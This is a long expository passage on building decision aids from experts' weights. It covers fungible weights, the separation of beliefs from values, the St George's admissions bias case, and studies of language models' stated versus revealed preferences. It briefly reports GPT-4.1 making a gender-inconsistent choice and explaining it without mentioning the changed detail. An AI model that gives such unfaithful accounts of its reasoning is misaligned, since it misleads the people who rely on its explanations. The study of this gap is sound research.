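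With three or more cues, infinitely many sets of weights are also almost as accurate as the best set. The statistician Niels Waller called them "fungible" weights in 2008. For the doctor's three cues, suppose the best weights for forecasting heart attacks are 60, 25 and 15, with a correlation of 0.60. If the cues vary independently and by the same amount, her fitted weights of 70, 25 and 5 reach 0.59, and so do her stated weights of 50, 30 and 20. A developer would need data on an enormous number of patients to see which of her two policies forecasts heart attacks better.

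Agreement among experts is weak evidence that their weights are right, for the same reason. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* models the correlation between two judges and finds that the correlation between the cues is central to it. Two doctors with quite different priorities can agree about most patients because the patients' risk factors tend to occur together.

### When weights matter

McClelland accepts this arithmetic but argues that attributes are seldom positively correlated in hard choices. If one treatment were the most effective, the safest and the cheapest, a hospital would choose it under any sensible weights. The weights matter when the hospital has to trade one attribute against another.

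This can happen even when good features generally go together. Strong applicants to graduate school, for example, tend to have both high test scores and high grades. But an admissions committee needs weights only to compare an applicant who has better scores with one who has better grades. Once the committee discards everyone whom another applicant beats on both measures, whichever of any two remaining applicants has better scores has worse grades.

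McClelland calculates how much worse a choice can be when the weights are wrong. In medical terms, suppose a patient can choose among many treatments, each scored from 0 to 1 on effectiveness and on freedom from side effects. The best available treatments lie on a quarter circle, so the squares of their two scores add up to 1. The patient gives effectiveness a weight of 0.75 and freedom from side effects a weight of 0.25.

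| Weights the aid uses (effectiveness, side effects) | Treatment it picks | Value to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.95, 0.32 | 0.79 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 0.32, 0.95 | 0.47 |

The patient loses 10 percent of the best possible value with equal weights and 40 percent with reversed weights. But the aid doesn't need exact weights, because any weight on side effects between 0.1 and 0.4 would give the patient at least 95 percent of the best value. For a choice like this one, a developer mostly needs to learn which attribute matters more and roughly by how much.

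The same problem affects real decisions. Newman reanalyzed the Automobile Club of Southern California's ratings of 24 cars on 11 attributes, where fuel economy traded off against acceleration and a roomy interior against a small exterior. McClelland reports that the car that ranked first under equal weights scored 59 points under the club's own weights, while the club's top car scored 68.

McClelland also reanalyzed the Denver bullets. Stopping effectiveness and freedom from injury had a correlation of −0.98, and only three of the 80 bullets could rank first under any weighted sum of the two. The least injurious bullet ranks first if stopping effectiveness has less than 0.33 of the weight, a compromise bullet ranks first between 0.33 and 0.54, and the most effective one ranks first above that. Hammond and Adelman's equal weights gave stopping effectiveness about a third of the total. On McClelland's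 scales, that is almost exactly where the choice switches from the least injurious bullet to the compromise, so a small change to these apparently neutral weights could have changed which bullet was chosen.

An aid that scores patients against a cut-off has the same problem near the cut-off, where patients such as A and B tend to have some bad values offset by good ones.

Accurate prediction doesn't justify copying an expert's weights when the task is to make value judgments. A doctor's weights may predict heart attacks well because her patients' risk factors tend to occur together, so many other weights would predict them equally well. That accuracy isn't evidence that she is right about how much survival is worth compared with cost or side effects, where different weights lead to different treatments.

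### What the expert still contributes

Models with random weights still depend on expert judgment. Someone had to choose the cues in Dawes's data and decide whether a high value of each was good or bad. If the computer had also chosen the signs at random, its models would have had an average correlation of zero with the outcome. In the hiring study, the random weights combined seven ratings made by the psychologists. The accuracy of 0.34 in the smaller retail group therefore depended on the psychologists' skill at assessing leadership or motivation, even though they combined the ratings poorly.

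Dawes's favorite demonstration used only two cues and their signs. A doctor asked him whether one of his models could predict how well the doctor got along with his wife, and Dawes proposed the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of fighting. In data from Missouri, only two of 30 happily married couples argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Nearly all of the insight in this formula is in the choice of cues and their signs, and an expert on marriage would probably gain little by adjusting the weights.

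Better weights can still improve prediction. In the psychiatric data, weights fitted to the outcomes reached 0.46 on new cases, compared with 0.34 for equal weights. The 861 patients were enough to estimate 11 weights fairly well. But the psychologists hadn't found those weights, since models of their judgments predicted about as well as models with random weights.

People can learn good weights when they get quick and clear feedback. John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, taught nine students to price imaginary diamonds from ratings of their cut, color, clarity and carats. Carats counted eight times as much as color, and a computer showed the true price after each of 100 diamonds. For the typical student, a policy fitted to their estimates gave scores that correlated at 0.97 with those from the best weights. The correlation was 0.94 for the weights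 students stated afterwards and 0.76 for equal weights. When a fitted policy beats equal weights this clearly, a developer has a reason to trust the expert's weights as well as the choice of cues.

In a second experiment, John and Edwards varied the correlations between the diamonds' qualities. When two qualities had a strong positive correlation, equally weighted scores correlated at 0.74 with the price. When two pairs had strong negative correlations, that figure fell to 0.28. Good weights mattered much more in the second case, but the students' weights generally matched the best ones less closely. Only four students did each version, so the evidence for this difference in learning is tentative.

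The doctor gets much slower and less clear feedback than these students did. Before concluding that her weights are good for forecasting, a developer should test her fitted policy against equal weights on new patients, including many whose risk factors conflict. If equal weights do as well, he should keep her list of cues, but he has no evidence that her weights are worth copying.

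## What an expert's decisions reveal besides values

In a value task, a cue may affect an expert's decisions because of her values, beliefs, habits or workload. Each of these can produce the same fitted weight, so a developer who copies her weights to capture her values may also copy the effects of the other three.

### Two doctors who make the same decisions

Two hypothetical doctors, Lee and Moreno, prescribe the same drug. Lee believes it helps 10 percent of 60-year-olds and 5 percent of 80-year-olds, and he values a benefit equally at both ages. Moreno believes it helps 10 percent at both ages, but she values a benefit half as much at 80, perhaps because an older patient has fewer years left. Each doctor ranks patients by multiplying the chance of a benefit by its value. Both give a 60-year-old a priority of 10.

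| | Believed chance of helping at 80 | Value of helping at 80 | Priority at 80 | Priority at 80 after a new trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | 5 percent | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Moreno | 10 percent | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

A regression would give age the same weight for both doctors. If a large trial then found that the drug helps 10 percent of patients at both ages, Lee should start treating 80-year-olds like 60-year-olds, while Moreno, who already believed this, would have no reason to change. A developer who had copied either doctor's decisions would have ended up with the same aid, and wouldn't know whether to update it.

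More decisions of the same kind wouldn't separate the doctors' beliefs about the chance of an outcome from the value they place on it, because only the product of the two affects what they do. Decision theorists have known about this problem for decades. *The shape of incomplete preferences* points out that differences in how much an outcome matters to someone can affect choices in exactly the same way as differences in belief.

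*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) adapts an example from letters between Leonard Savage and the game theorist Robert Aumann. A man is paralyzed, and his wife thinks he has a 10 percent chance of recovering within a year. Economists usually infer beliefs from bets, but she would enjoy money more if he recovered and could share it with her. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to her in that case, she would bet as though his chance were 18 percent. Someone who saw only her bets couldn't tell what chance she thought he had. Savage admitted the problem was serious but said he would live with it "until something better comes along".

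Failing to separate an expert's beliefs from their values does no harm if the aim is only to predict choices in familiar conditions. *Belief identification by proxy* (2023) makes this point by noting that every combination of belief and value that fits the wife's past choices predicts her insurance purchases equally well. An aid copied from Lee would likewise match his decisions until the trial came out. But medical evidence changes often, and each change could make the copy wrong.

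### Preferences and mistakes

Lee and Moreno both act sensibly on their beliefs and values. If an expert may also reason badly, many more explanations fit the same decisions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide the causes of behavior into two parts. A "reward function" specifies how much a person wants each result, and a "planner", which reflects the person's skill and biases, turns those wants into actions. They assume an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and ask whether the observer can work out the two parts from that.

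An observer can't infer a person's values from behavior alone, because for any behavior and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behavior. One such planner simply produces the behavior whatever the person wants. Each row below predicts the same prescriptions from a doctor.

| What the doctor wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Healthy patients | Fairly well, with some biases |
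| Nothing | By fixed rules that ignore what she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| To avoid doing what she does | By always taking the option she wants least |
| Sick patients | By pursuing the opposite of what she wants, fairly well and with some biases |

Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the doctor's decisions, so none can be much shorter than a program that only reproduces them. The three middle rows need just a line or two more than that. The sensible explanation in the top row is probably longer, because it must also specify how strong each of the doctor's biases is and when it operates. The last row is the top row with two minus signs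 added, so it is about the same length. A preference for simplicity would therefore favor the absurd explanations in the middle rows over the sensible one.

The argument about the absurd explanations holds for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support informally. For instance, they note that people have tried for thousands of years to define rationality and still disagree. Watching the doctor in more situations might not help, because the explanation with two minus signs makes the same predictions as the sensible one in all of them.

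A doctor's prescriptions alone can't rule out that she is trying to make patients sick and failing at it. People rule it out by making assumptions about what doctors want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and think people share many of them, which would explain why we often agree about what others want. We agree less about subtler cases. If the doctor gives family history a weight of only 5 percent, one colleague may think she is neglecting it and another may think she is acting on principle, and more prescriptions of the same kind won't show who is right.

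### Ways to separate beliefs from values

Researchers who infer preferences from behavior usually assume something about how people decide. Economists often assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the real frequencies. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a strong assumption. An analyst who knew the trial's result and assumed that Lee had known it too would wrongly conclude that he gives benefits to older patients half weight, and his mistaken belief would be built into the aid as a value. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns more generally that inferred preferences can be very sensitive to errors in the assumed model of behavior.

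Making no assumptions about what people want is no safer. Rawat and Rust show that an analyst can fit anyone's behavior perfectly by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward, like the explanation that the doctor wants to do exactly what she does, treats every habit as a goal. Predictions based on it can fail when the environment changes.

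A better way to tell Lee from Moreno would be to observe them in a second setting. A developer could invent patients and print on every case that the drug has a 10 percent chance of helping. If the doctors accept that figure, Lee will treat patients of both ages alike and Moreno won't. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine the person's rewards, up to a constant. The observer still needs to know how the person turns wants into actions, so this approach can't rule out the doctor who wants sick patients.

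Researchers can also study tasks in which they already know what people want. In a 2025 study that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game and inferred their beliefs about their chances from the direction of their serves. *Supervised Reward Inference* similarly recommends using tasks with known rewards to learn how people's behavior relates to their goals. A hospital could pay Lee and Moreno for accurate forecasts of which patients the drug will help. If both wanted the money, Lee's forecasts for 80-year-olds would be half as high as Moreno's.

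Asking the doctors what they believe is simpler still, but they may not answer honestly. Moreno might find it easier to tell a colleague that the drug works poorly in 80-year-olds than to say that she gives older patients less weight. Paying the doctors for accurate answers should help, since neither has much personal stake in how strangers respond to the drug.

For people who do have a stake, like the wife, Tsakas proposes bets on a different event. Suppose her husband joins a drug trial in which he has a 50 percent chance of getting a placebo. Once his health is settled, she doesn't care which treatment he had, so her bets about the placebo are undistorted. Researchers ask her to make two bets that he got the placebo, one that counts only if he recovers and one that counts only if he doesn't. Suppose her bets imply that the chance he got the placebo is 25 percent if he recovers and 56.25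 percent if he doesn't. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average 50 percent, so she must give him a 20 percent chance of recovering in the trial. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 25 percent of 20 percent, or 5 percent. Since he has a 50 percent chance of getting the placebo, she must privately believe that his chance of recovering without the drug is 10 percent.

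Once a developer knows the doctors' beliefs, the aid can store them separately from the doctors' values. When the trial comes out, the developer replaces the stored chance of benefit and leaves the values alone, which changes Lee's aid but not Moreno's.

### Measuring a language model's beliefs and costs

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used this approach on language models in four diagnosis tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They gave each model a case description and asked for the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, the model had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The researchers then estimated the costs that would best explain its decisions, given its probabilities.

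With p for the probability of disease, the expected costs are:

- diagnosing the disease: (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out: p × the cost of a missed case
- deferring: a fixed cost

Suppose a model that can't defer switches to diagnosing the disease when p rises above 0.2. The expected costs of diagnosing and not diagnosing are equal at that point, so the model treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm (0.8 divided by 0.2). If its decisions in those cases actually depended on a probability of 0.4, the ratio would be only 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4). The researchers therefore needed the probabilities to interpret the decisions.

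They also asked the models to state their own costs. The table shows the percentage of decisions that matched what each set of costs implied. All the models date from 2025, and GPT-5 appears at two levels of reasoning effort.

| | Stated costs | Costs fitted to decisions | Fitted costs, after the model saw the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 24 | 82 | 90 |
| GPT-5, high | 58 | 75 | 99 |
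| Llama 4 Scout | 55 | 61 | 91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41 | 73 | 99 |

The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers chose them to explain these same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which makes their decisions easy to match. Even so, the stated costs described the models' decisions poorly, particularly for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

The last column suggests that beliefs and values may not separate as neatly as they do for Lee and Moreno. Showing a model the true probability should have corrected its belief without changing its costs. Instead, the models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much each model's losses would fall if only its beliefs changed, and these predictions had a −0.26 correlation with the actual improvements. When they also let the costs change, using costs fitted to the new decisions,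 the correlation was 0.75.

Doctors may react similarly. If Lee sees a definite figure on every case, he may become more willing to prescribe to everyone, and his new belief about 80-year-olds wouldn't explain that change. A developer who prints probabilities on cases should check whether the doctor's other weights have changed too.

In the study, random errors of about 10 percent in the reported probabilities changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5 percent. If a model or a doctor always reported probabilities that were too low, the error would be harder to detect because the fitted costs would compensate for it.

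### Workload, incentives and prejudice

A third hypothetical doctor, Shah, believes the drug helps 10 percent of patients at both ages, and she values patients of both ages equally. But her clinic is short of appointments, and an 80-year-old on the drug needs two follow-up visits a year while a 60-year-old needs one. She gives priority to the patients who gain most per visit, so she ranks patients as Lee and Moreno do. If the clinic hires a nurse to do the follow-ups, Shah should change her policy. An aid copied from her old decisions would still put 60-year-olds first, even though appointments were no longer scarce.

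*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that inferred rewards can reflect beliefs and constraints when a model leaves out relevant information. In medicine, they could also reflect a habit from medical school, a bonus for meeting prescribing targets or a fear of lawsuits. As with the penalty for missed appointments, a developer can include some of these influences, such as how full the clinic was each day, when fitting the weights and then leave them out of the aid. But this works only for influences that varied. If Shah's clinic was always short of appointments, no regression on her decisions could separate the effect of the shortage from the effect of her view of older patients.

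Prejudice can enter an aid in the same way, as it did at St George's Hospital Medical School in London. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, describes the case. A member of staff wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview, aiming to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors. He studied how the selectors chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a correlation of 90 to 95 percent with the panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all of the initial selection.

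The program gave women and people with non-European names a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in 1986. The commission found the school guilty of discrimination and concluded that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year might have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reproduced the panel's existing bias. Many of the staff didn't know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias.

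The close fit that made the program look successful also meant that it had copied the prejudice. The school still admitted a higher proportion of students from ethnic minorities than most other London medical schools, so comparing its admissions totals with theirs might not have raised concern.

The panel's motives may have been as mixed as those of Lee and Moreno. Some members might have marked down foreign names because they thought the applicants would speak poor English, and others because they didn't want them as colleagues. Lowry and Macpherson say that everyone who applied on this form would have had a good command of English. Learning this would have given only the first group a reason to change their decisions. The school had good reason to remove the penalty whatever the motive, so it didn't need to find out which was at work. A hospital would need to know the motive for using a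 cue like age, because it might accept one motive and reject another.

### Rating and choosing

A doctor's weights can also depend on the task the developer gives her. He could ask her to choose between two patients, rate each one separately, or match them, for instance by saying how much higher one patient's blood pressure must be to offset the other's higher cholesterol. If her weights were fixed, all three tasks would reveal the same ones.

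In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people compared options that differed on two attributes, such as price and quality. They favored the option that was better on the more important attribute most often when choosing between options, less often when rating them, and least often when matching them, which means adjusting one option until both are equally attractive. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that the most important attribute gets more weight when the task is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal.

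Suppose the doctor says that a cholesterol difference of 0.1 is worth a blood pressure difference of 0.2. Her matching weight on cholesterol is then twice her weight on blood pressure. The developer shows her pairs of patients who are exactly equal by this standard, and she picks the one with the higher cholesterol 70 percent of the time, so her choices imply a ratio above two. Her weights of 70, 25 and 5 came from ratings. On this evidence, weights fitted to her choices would probably put even more on cholesterol.

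People can also rank things differently in different tasks. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found that people's attractiveness ratings ranked simple gambles differently from the prices they would pay. The researchers argue that people combine the information differently in each task, and that their data don't fit a theory in which only the weights change. If they are right, averaging the weights from two tasks would produce a rule that people use in neither task.

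A developer can at least collect decisions of the same kind the aid will make. If the aid will decide who gets the last appointment, he should ask the doctor to choose between patients, and if it will score one patient at a time, he should ask her to rate patients one at a time. The aid will then copy the doctor better, although this doesn't show which task reveals her values.

### Asking the same moral question ten times

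People don't always give the same answer to the same question, even when it is asked in the same form. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people online to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features changed to make the repetition less obvious.

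The larger of their two studies included 52 people who answered at least half of the questions. Three of the repeated pairs were easy, and people gave the same answer at least 99 percent of the time. The other three were hard. In one of these, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and supported an elderly relative, while the second would gain 20 years, had waited three and supported nobody. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the transplant. People chose the first patient 53 percent of the time.

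On the hard pairs, participants gave their own more common answer 86 to 88 percent of the time on average. If someone does so 86 percent of the time, two of their answers to the same pair will differ about 24 percent of the time. Some participants never changed their answer to a hard pair, while others split evenly, and only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs. Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2023 study, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their judgment on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others.

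The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models on every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of the pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73 percent. The gap would probably be wider in an even comparison, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions and so were more precise. Models fitted to single sessions of a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed on only 89 percent of the pairs. Having too few answers could therefore explain more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models, if the participants' rules were about as easy to learn as the simulated one.

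The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, mostly from the United States. Doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently, but developers can't tell if they ask each person only once. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's views on kidney allocation repeatedly, so that a model is more likely to reflect deeply held views than fleeting ones. Repeated sampling can show which answers someone keeps giving, but those answers could still come from a lasting prejudice.

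### Error, indecision or context

An aid with one fixed set of weights removes all of this inconsistency. That usually helps in a prediction task, but what the aid loses in a value task depends on why the expert's answers varied.

Some changes of answer are errors, and an aid loses nothing by leaving them out. But careless clicking doesn't seem to explain much of the inconsistency in the kidney study. In the larger study, each choice brought up a confirmation window, and participants went back less than 2 percent of the time on the repeated pairs. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For the pair with the 53 percent split, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual ones.

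Indecision seems a more natural explanation. Boerstler and colleagues scored the patients using each participant's fitted weights and found that participants changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close. But random error would produce the same pattern, because a small scoring mistake is more likely to reverse a narrow gap than a wide one. The researchers don't claim to have found a single cause.

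If the doctor is undecided, a fixed set of weights turns her near-tie into a rule. In the pair where 53 percent of the choices went to one patient, an aid that followed the majority would give that kind of patient the kidney every time, although people had chosen the other kind almost as often. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients still care who gets the kidney, even if the person deciding is indifferent. A developer can't just discard these cases, because close decisions are the best evidence of where an expert draws the line. The aid could instead mark them as close and leave them to a lottery, a committee or the doctor.

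A doctor can be undecided between two patients because they seem equally deserving or because she can't compare their claims. To find out which, a developer could add one year to one patient's expected gain and ask her again. If the two had seemed exactly equal, she should now choose that patient. If she is torn between years of life and time spent waiting, one more year probably won't settle it. A lottery seems fair when the patients are equally deserving, but if she can't compare their claims, it may be better for the hospital to debate how to weigh them before anyone automates the decision.

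An expert's answers may also vary because the context changed. Suppose she gives an appointment to an older patient because the last three went to younger ones, and she wants to be fair across cases. If the record listed only the two patients' cues, she would look inconsistent, and an aid fitted to it would miss her principle. To capture it, the developer would have to include her recent decisions as cues. But if her answer depended on which patient appeared on the left of the screen, the developer could remove that influence without losing anything she would defend.

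The doctor may also have changed her mind. The kidney study's measure of stability ignores the order of the answers, so someone who switched once, halfway through, would get the same score as someone who alternated from day to day. If the doctor favored younger patients all spring and has since favored those who waited longest, a model fitted to her whole record would reflect a compromise she never held. The developer should look at her answers in order and, if she confirms that she changed her mind, use only the later ones.

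## Experiments that gave AI systems stated principles or past choices

A language model can use an expert's policy without anyone turning it into numbers first. A developer could give the model a doctor's written principles, or a list of her past decisions, and ask what she would do with the next patient. In 2026 two economists compared these methods, using decisions about lotteries instead of patients.

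### Thirteen lotteries and a few lines of instructions

For *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) recruited American adults online and had them choose between two lotteries 13 times. In the easy questions one lottery was plainly better, and in the hard ones the two paid similar amounts on average. With their answers still on the screen, participants wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. They had to spend at least a minute on this, and their bonus could depend on what the agent chose. Then they chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with an AI's predictions.

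The researchers left out six people whose instructions were uninformative and 23 who had pasted text into their instructions, because an AI might have written that text. For the remaining 267, they had Claude Opus 4.5, one of the leading models at the time, predict the new choices from different kinds of information. The last row of the table shows a standard economic model for comparison.

| Basis for the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
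|---|---|
| Claude, knowing nothing about the person | 65 percent |
| Claude, from two easy past choices | 68 percent |
| Claude, from the person's written instructions | 71 percent |
| Claude, from an AI-written description of the 13 past choices | 73 percent |
| Claude, from the 13 past choices | 74 percent |
| Economic model fitted to the 13 past choices | 75 percent |

Past choices beat written instructions by about three percentage points, which is less than half a question per person. But Claude got 65 percent right without any personal information, so the choices added nine points and the instructions only six. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they weren't answers to easy questions. Nearly everyone answers those the same way, so Claude can learn little about any one person from them.

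The economic model is a policy fitted to each person's 13 choices. It estimates how strongly that person avoids risk and allows for random slips, much like the earlier formula for the doctor's choices between patients. Claude's predictions from the same choices were no better. A developer with a short list of well-defined cues may therefore gain little accuracy by replacing a regression with a language model.

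Claude wrote each AI-written description from one person's 13 choices and the directions that person had received. Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, while people's own averaged 239, or about 40 words. People wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value". Predictions from Claude's descriptions were about as accurate as predictions from the choices themselves.

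Ellis and Huang conclude that words can convey the information in people's choices, but that people have trouble finding those words. Their result doesn't show whether people don't know what drives their choices or can't put it into writing. Claude saw only the choices, so it described whatever pattern it found in them, while a participant may have had a different idea of what mattered. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the descriptions. When the researchers repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, it reached 71 percent accuracy with its own descriptions, no better than with people's instructions, and 74 percent with Claude's.

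The better method varied from person to person. Past choices gave better predictions for 46 percent of people and written instructions for 28 percent, with ties for the rest. Before seeing any results, participants chose which method an agent acting for them would use. Among those for whom the methods differed, 56 percent picked the better one, which is not reliably better than chance. Most had picked a method they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on the doctor to say whether her principles or her records describe her better, but can test both on decisions held back for that purpose.

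### What counts as a correct prediction

All of these scores measure whether predictions match what the person later chose, which assumes that the revealed policy is the right one to copy. Suppose someone writes that the agent should always take the higher average payout, then nervously picks a safer lottery. A prediction that follows the instructions is counted as wrong, although the person might say that the choice was the mistake.

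Six of the 13 questions in each set were designed to bring out this kind of conflict. With made-up prizes, one pair of questions works like this:

- $30 for certain, or an 80 percent chance of $40
- a 25 percent chance of $30, or a 20 percent chance of $40

The second question is the same as the first, except that both chances of winning are divided by four. According to the standard theory of rational choice, anyone who chooses the $30 in one question should choose it in the other, but many people switch. Savage made a similar switch with his gambles and then decided it was an error.

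For people who never reversed themselves on the early questions, instructions and past choices gave about equally accurate predictions. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by about 4 points and of predictions from choices by about 2.6. For people with all four possible reversals, predictions from choices were roughly 7 points more accurate. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences that are harder to describe. That may be right, but some of them might have reacted as Savage did if shown their reversals. An agent that ignored the reversals would then have served them better than one that reproduced them.

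Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences can be unclear when their stated and revealed preferences differ. A comparison that didn't favor choices would need another standard, such as which agent's decisions people endorse after seeing both agents' decisions and the reasons for them.

The participants were also laypeople choosing lotteries. The screen showed everything relevant, including each lottery's average payout, and only the participant's own money was at stake. Few of them had probably ever needed to explain how they choose lotteries. Doctors have to justify their prescriptions to patients and colleagues, so they may be better at writing instructions, although they may also repeat what they learned in medical school.

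### When instructions and choices conflict

A developer can give a model both the expert's instructions and her decisions, but the model then needs a way to resolve conflicts between them. In the lottery experiment, Claude's predictions from the instructions alone differed from its predictions from the decisions alone on 25 percent of questions. When Claude had both sources, its predictions on those questions matched the instructions 67 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, the figure was 49 percent on the questions where its own predictions conflicted.

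Each question had only two options, so exactly one prediction was correct whenever the two differed. Past choices were 3.4 points more accurate overall, which implies, from the published figures, that they were right in about 57 percent of these conflicts. Claude therefore leaned toward the slightly less accurate source. When the two predictions agreed, they were right about 80 percent of the time, so disagreement is a useful warning. An aid that detected it could ask the doctor instead of guessing.

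Ellis and Huang link the difference between the models to their training, since Anthropic trains Claude on written principles and OpenAI relies on human ratings of answers. This is only a conjecture, because training a model to follow principles about harm needn't make it rely on a stranger's account of how they choose lotteries, and the two companies' methods differ in many other ways. Whatever the cause, if a developer supplies both sources without saying which takes priority, the one that prevails will depend on the model he uses.

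### Whether models act on the principles they state

An aid that works from written principles also has to apply them to particular cases. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the document's ideals. Researchers have tested models for a similar gap by asking them what they value in general and then giving them situations where those values matter.

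*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared how often AI models favored a principle in general with how often their choices in specific situations fitted it. To measure the general preference, the researchers asked 23 general questions about topics such as fairness, risk and moral dilemmas, each in ten wordings. On average, the two rates differed by 37 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and by about 36 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

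Some of these gaps may not be inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 answered that it was acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It also answered that a self-driving car should swerve into one person to avoid five, but not into two people. Gu and colleagues count the two-person answer as a departure from the stated principle, but the general question mentioned only one life. The model's answers may reflect a more specific principle that a yes-or-no question could not capture.

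In another example, which is harder to excuse, researchers told GPT-4.1 that it was Peter and had to choose between an average-looking woman who earned $90,000 and a very attractive one who earned $70,000. It chose the attractive one. When it was told it was Kate, choosing between two men who matched the women in looks and income, it chose the higher earner. It explained Kate's choice in terms of compatibility and long-term stability and never mentioned that she was a woman, one of the few details that had changed. The shoppers made the same kind of mistake when they denied that the position of the stockings mattered.

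The size of the gap also depends on which answers the researchers allow. Gu and colleagues dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet from their comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84 percent of the general questions, even when told to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in 24 models, using 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from principles that AI companies had published. The researchers derived each model's stated ranking by having it compare the values two at a time in the abstract, then derived its revealed ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflicted.

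When the models had to choose one option every time, the correlation between the rankings varied widely across models. The rankings matched much more closely when the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and those answers were excluded. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

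Some models gave neutral answers to almost every dilemma in the last test, which left few choices to build a ranking from, so the low correlations don't show that models acted against their principles. The improvement from allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions is more informative. It suggests that forced answers had mixed the models' firm priorities with arbitrary ones, just as a forced choice between two kidney patients can turn a person's indecision into a rule. A developer who asks an expert to rank her principles should let her say that two of them are tied, or that the answer depends on the case.

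Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by giving each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before it faced the dilemmas. A few models followed the ranking more closely, but many followed it less closely, including all the Claude models tested. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which similar instructions improved agreement by about 23 percent for a set of three values but only about 4 percent for a set of six.

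Part of the trouble may be the familiar problem of ranges, since a ranking doesn't specify how much creativity to give up for a given gain in privacy. The instructions in the lottery experiment were more useful, perhaps because each person wrote them for one narrow kind of choice. A prescribing aid would probably work better with a few sentences about trade-offs between particular risks than with a ranked list of the hospital's values.

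### Models that report their own weights

A doctor or patient may want to ask an AI decision aid which factors mattered in its decisions. Its answer is a stated policy, which researchers can compare with the weights fitted to those decisions, as they do with people.

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 customers with random preferences, so that models couldn't guess them from common sense. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo and might have liked low ceilings and hated natural light. Each customer had a weight between −100 and 100 on each of five attributes. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each customer, without showing the models the weights. Regressions on the models' later choices recovered weights that correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had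 largely learned the preferences.

The researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, in separate conversations that didn't include the models' earlier choices. The table shows the correlations between the reported weights and the weights fitted to the models' choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Invented preferences, before training in self-report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
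| Invented preferences, after training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| The model's own assumptions about new customers, before | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The model's own assumptions about new customers, after | 0.71 | 0.70 |

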